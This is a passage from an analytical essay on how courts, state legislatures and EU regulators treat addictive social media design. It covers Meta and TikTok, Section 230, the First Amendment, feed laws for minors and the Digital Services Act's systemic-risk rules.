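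The order's statement that it grants no relief concerning Meta's algorithms is also slightly too strong, because the order bars Meta from recommending minors' accounts to strangers. That rule is easy to state and check, but nobody has an equally simple rule for which videos a tired teenager should see.

Meta said it would appeal. The order covers only one state and sets no deadline for the new features, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). In the same report, the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley welcomed the order to hide like counts but was disappointed that the judge had spared features she considers very important causes of problematic use.

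### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, an online service cannot "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If one user defames another on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but generally not Meta. The addiction cases depend on whether this protection also covers a company's choices about how to present other people's posts.

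Several courts have decided that Section 230 does not cover design claims. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed the parents of boys who had died in a high-speed car crash to sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The claim concerned Snapchat's own product, not anything users had posted. In 2025, Nevada's highest court allowed a claim to proceed that TikTok had designed its app to keep young people on it for as long as possible.

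On April 10, 2026, Massachusetts' highest court unanimously let the state's case against Meta go ahead. CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026) reports that the court found the state was not trying to hold Meta liable for content created by users. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) explains that the decision removed one defence but left open whether Meta had done anything wrong.

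Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a prominent defender of Section 230, thinks there is no real distinction between design and content, because a social media service consists of other people's posts and configuring it means deciding how to publish them. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, he writes that the Massachusetts decision severely limits Section 230 in that state and may eliminate it. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) makes the related point that infinite scroll and autoplay do nothing unless the posts make people want to continue.

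This is true, but it does not show that the posts alone are to blame. Dull videos would not keep anyone up until half past twelve, but gripping ones might not either if they stopped after each episode. When a harm needs two causes, a court can hold someone responsible for one of them. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* compared social media to a slot machine that knows a player's favourite games and starts the next round automatically. On this view, a claim about the platform's design requires the company not to build a particular feature, but does not require it to police what users write.

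The argument is more convincing for notifications and autoplay than for ranking. A platform can turn off autoplay and still show the same videos, but changing its ranking changes which posts people see. Kleinberg and colleagues' "moreishness" is also a property of the videos themselves. Biedscheid's order reflects this difficulty. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the case concerned design, then declined to change the ranking because doing so would affect how content appears. The two positions are compatible if awarding damages restricts speech less than dictating a company's feed does, but large damages could have much the same effect.

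An argument that overcomes Section 230 can also strengthen a company's First Amendment defense. In 2024, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom its algorithm had promoted a video of a dangerous challenge. The court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which protects companies from liability for other people's speech, did not apply. The First Amendment, however, protects a company's own expression.

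In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority treated a platform's selection of posts according to its own standards as protected expression, but expressly did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A ranking that only predicts clicks might therefore have less protection than an editor's choices. Most large feeds both predict engagement and demote posts that break the platform's rules.

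Critics also worry that plaintiffs' victories could do harm. Goldman expects companies to redesign their services for everyone, which would hurt people who benefit from them and had no voice in the trials. Biedscheid acknowledged such benefits, including for members of marginalized groups who lack safe communities offline. Timm, interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*, agrees that heavy use is probably bad for people but warns that the remedy could be worse. This objection is strongest against damages, because a company can't tell from a jury's award which change would have been enough. A cautious company might remove lawful posts about depression or eating disorders but keep the ranking that makes people scroll.

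### State laws on feeds for minors

Legislators can apply one rule to every platform, which answers the judge's concern about competition. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds". The term covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user, with exceptions such as posts from accounts they follow. Companies need a parent's consent to show such a feed to someone they know is a minor, and both laws restrict notifications at night.

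These laws regulate ranking more directly than any of the verdicts did. A child without permission would get something close to a chronological feed of the accounts she follows. The experiments described earlier suggest that this would reduce her time on the app, at least if she was used to a ranked feed, but they give less reason to expect that she would feel better. The laws also treat all personalization alike, so a feed that learned what a teenager valued on reflection would need the same permission as one that maximized watch time.

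NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law, including its restriction on feeds, while the case continued. Courts do not yet agree, however, on which features count as speech. The appeals court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because it considered the rule a content-based restriction on speech. Eleven months later, Biedscheid ordered Meta to hide like counts, reasoning that they have little to do with content.

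### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, comes closest to Smuha's proposal. It applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess their systemic risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. The assessment must consider how the design of the recommender system contributes to these risks.

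Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, and lists adapting the recommender system as one option. Other articles require independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It does not have to find an injured user, show that one group fared worse than another, or prove that the company misled anyone.

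On February 6, 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. In its view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. Biedscheid would later leave these features alone. TikTok called the findings false and said it would challenge them.

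The Commission issued preliminary findings on Meta in July and on TikTok again in November. These are accusations, which a company can answer before any decision, and it can also offer changes to end the case. In 2024, after the Commission raised concerns about addiction, TikTok permanently withdrew a scheme in the EU that gave people points for watching videos. The scheme was separate from the ranking, so ending it was a much smaller concession than replacing the recommender would be.

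Article 38 of the act also gives adults a choice by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, brought the case and did not have to identify a user whose health had suffered. Meta said it would appeal.

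The European approach has its own weaknesses. Companies write their own risk assessments, and the requirement that their measures be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" is open to interpretation. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok's design in February 2024 and took two years to reach preliminary findings. It must also show that a company's measures are inadequate, which is difficult when nobody has measured how much harm the ranking causes. Smuha's warning about metrics applies in the EU as much as in New Mexico, although EU regulators can at least demand the company's data.

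### Adults and polarization

The American cases succeeded without a protected group, but most of them rely on another identifiable class, children. K.G.M. was an adult when she testified, but the question on the form was whether YouTube was dangerous "when used by a minor". The New Mexico jury counted only people under 18. Biedscheid's decree limits notifications, time and like counts only for minors, and requires that adults see a banner with links to safety information once a month.

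Age works differently here from a protected characteristic, because nobody had to prove that children fared worse than adults. Childhood helps answer the objection that users choose to scroll. Meta's own research described teenagers as driven by emotion and novelty, without mature judgment to restrain them. A court can therefore discount a teenager's apparent consent more easily than an adult's, although adults such as the late-night viewer also fail to stop when they mean to. This explanation is an inference from the evidence the courts emphasized.

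Making children the protected class also creates a practical problem, because the platform has to know which users are children. Biedscheid called age verification the key to safety, but federal privacy law limits the data companies can collect from children under 13. He adopted Meta's age-verification proposals while calling them "far from ideal or sufficient". Turning off autoplay for everyone would require no age checks, but it would also restrict adults who like it.

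In principle, some of these claims could protect adults. Consumer law covers adults who are misled, and New Mexico's nuisance statute refers to harm affecting "any number of citizens". To prove nuisance, a state would still have to show that adults' compulsive use harms the public, for instance when tired drivers cause accidents. Lost sleep that affects only the adults themselves would be a private harm, like that of the landowners beside the polluted stream.

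Polarization is harder to address through the American legal routes. A negligence claim needs an injured person, and no voter can show that a feed made her opponents dislike her. Consumer law would apply only if a company had misled people about the effect or a court considered the ranking itself unfair. Public nuisance seems the most natural fit, because a functioning democracy is something people share, but it would require proof of causation that the experiments do not provide.

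The remedy would be harder still. Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostility between the parties by moving down posts that expressed particular political attitudes. A company may do that voluntarily, but if an American court ordered it, the government would be demoting political speech because of its content, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. A court could more easily order a change that ignored content, such as a chronological feed, but in the 2020 experiment switching to one did not measurably reduce polarization.

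The Digital Services Act lets regulators raise a recommender's effects on public debate, because its list of systemic risks includes effects on civic discourse. In December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough about election risks linked to its recommender. In January 2026, it extended an investigation of X to cover risks from that platform's recommender. European law also protects free expression, so the Commission would have to show that any change to political content was proportionate. It would first need evidence that the ranking damages public debate, which a user's medical records cannot provide.
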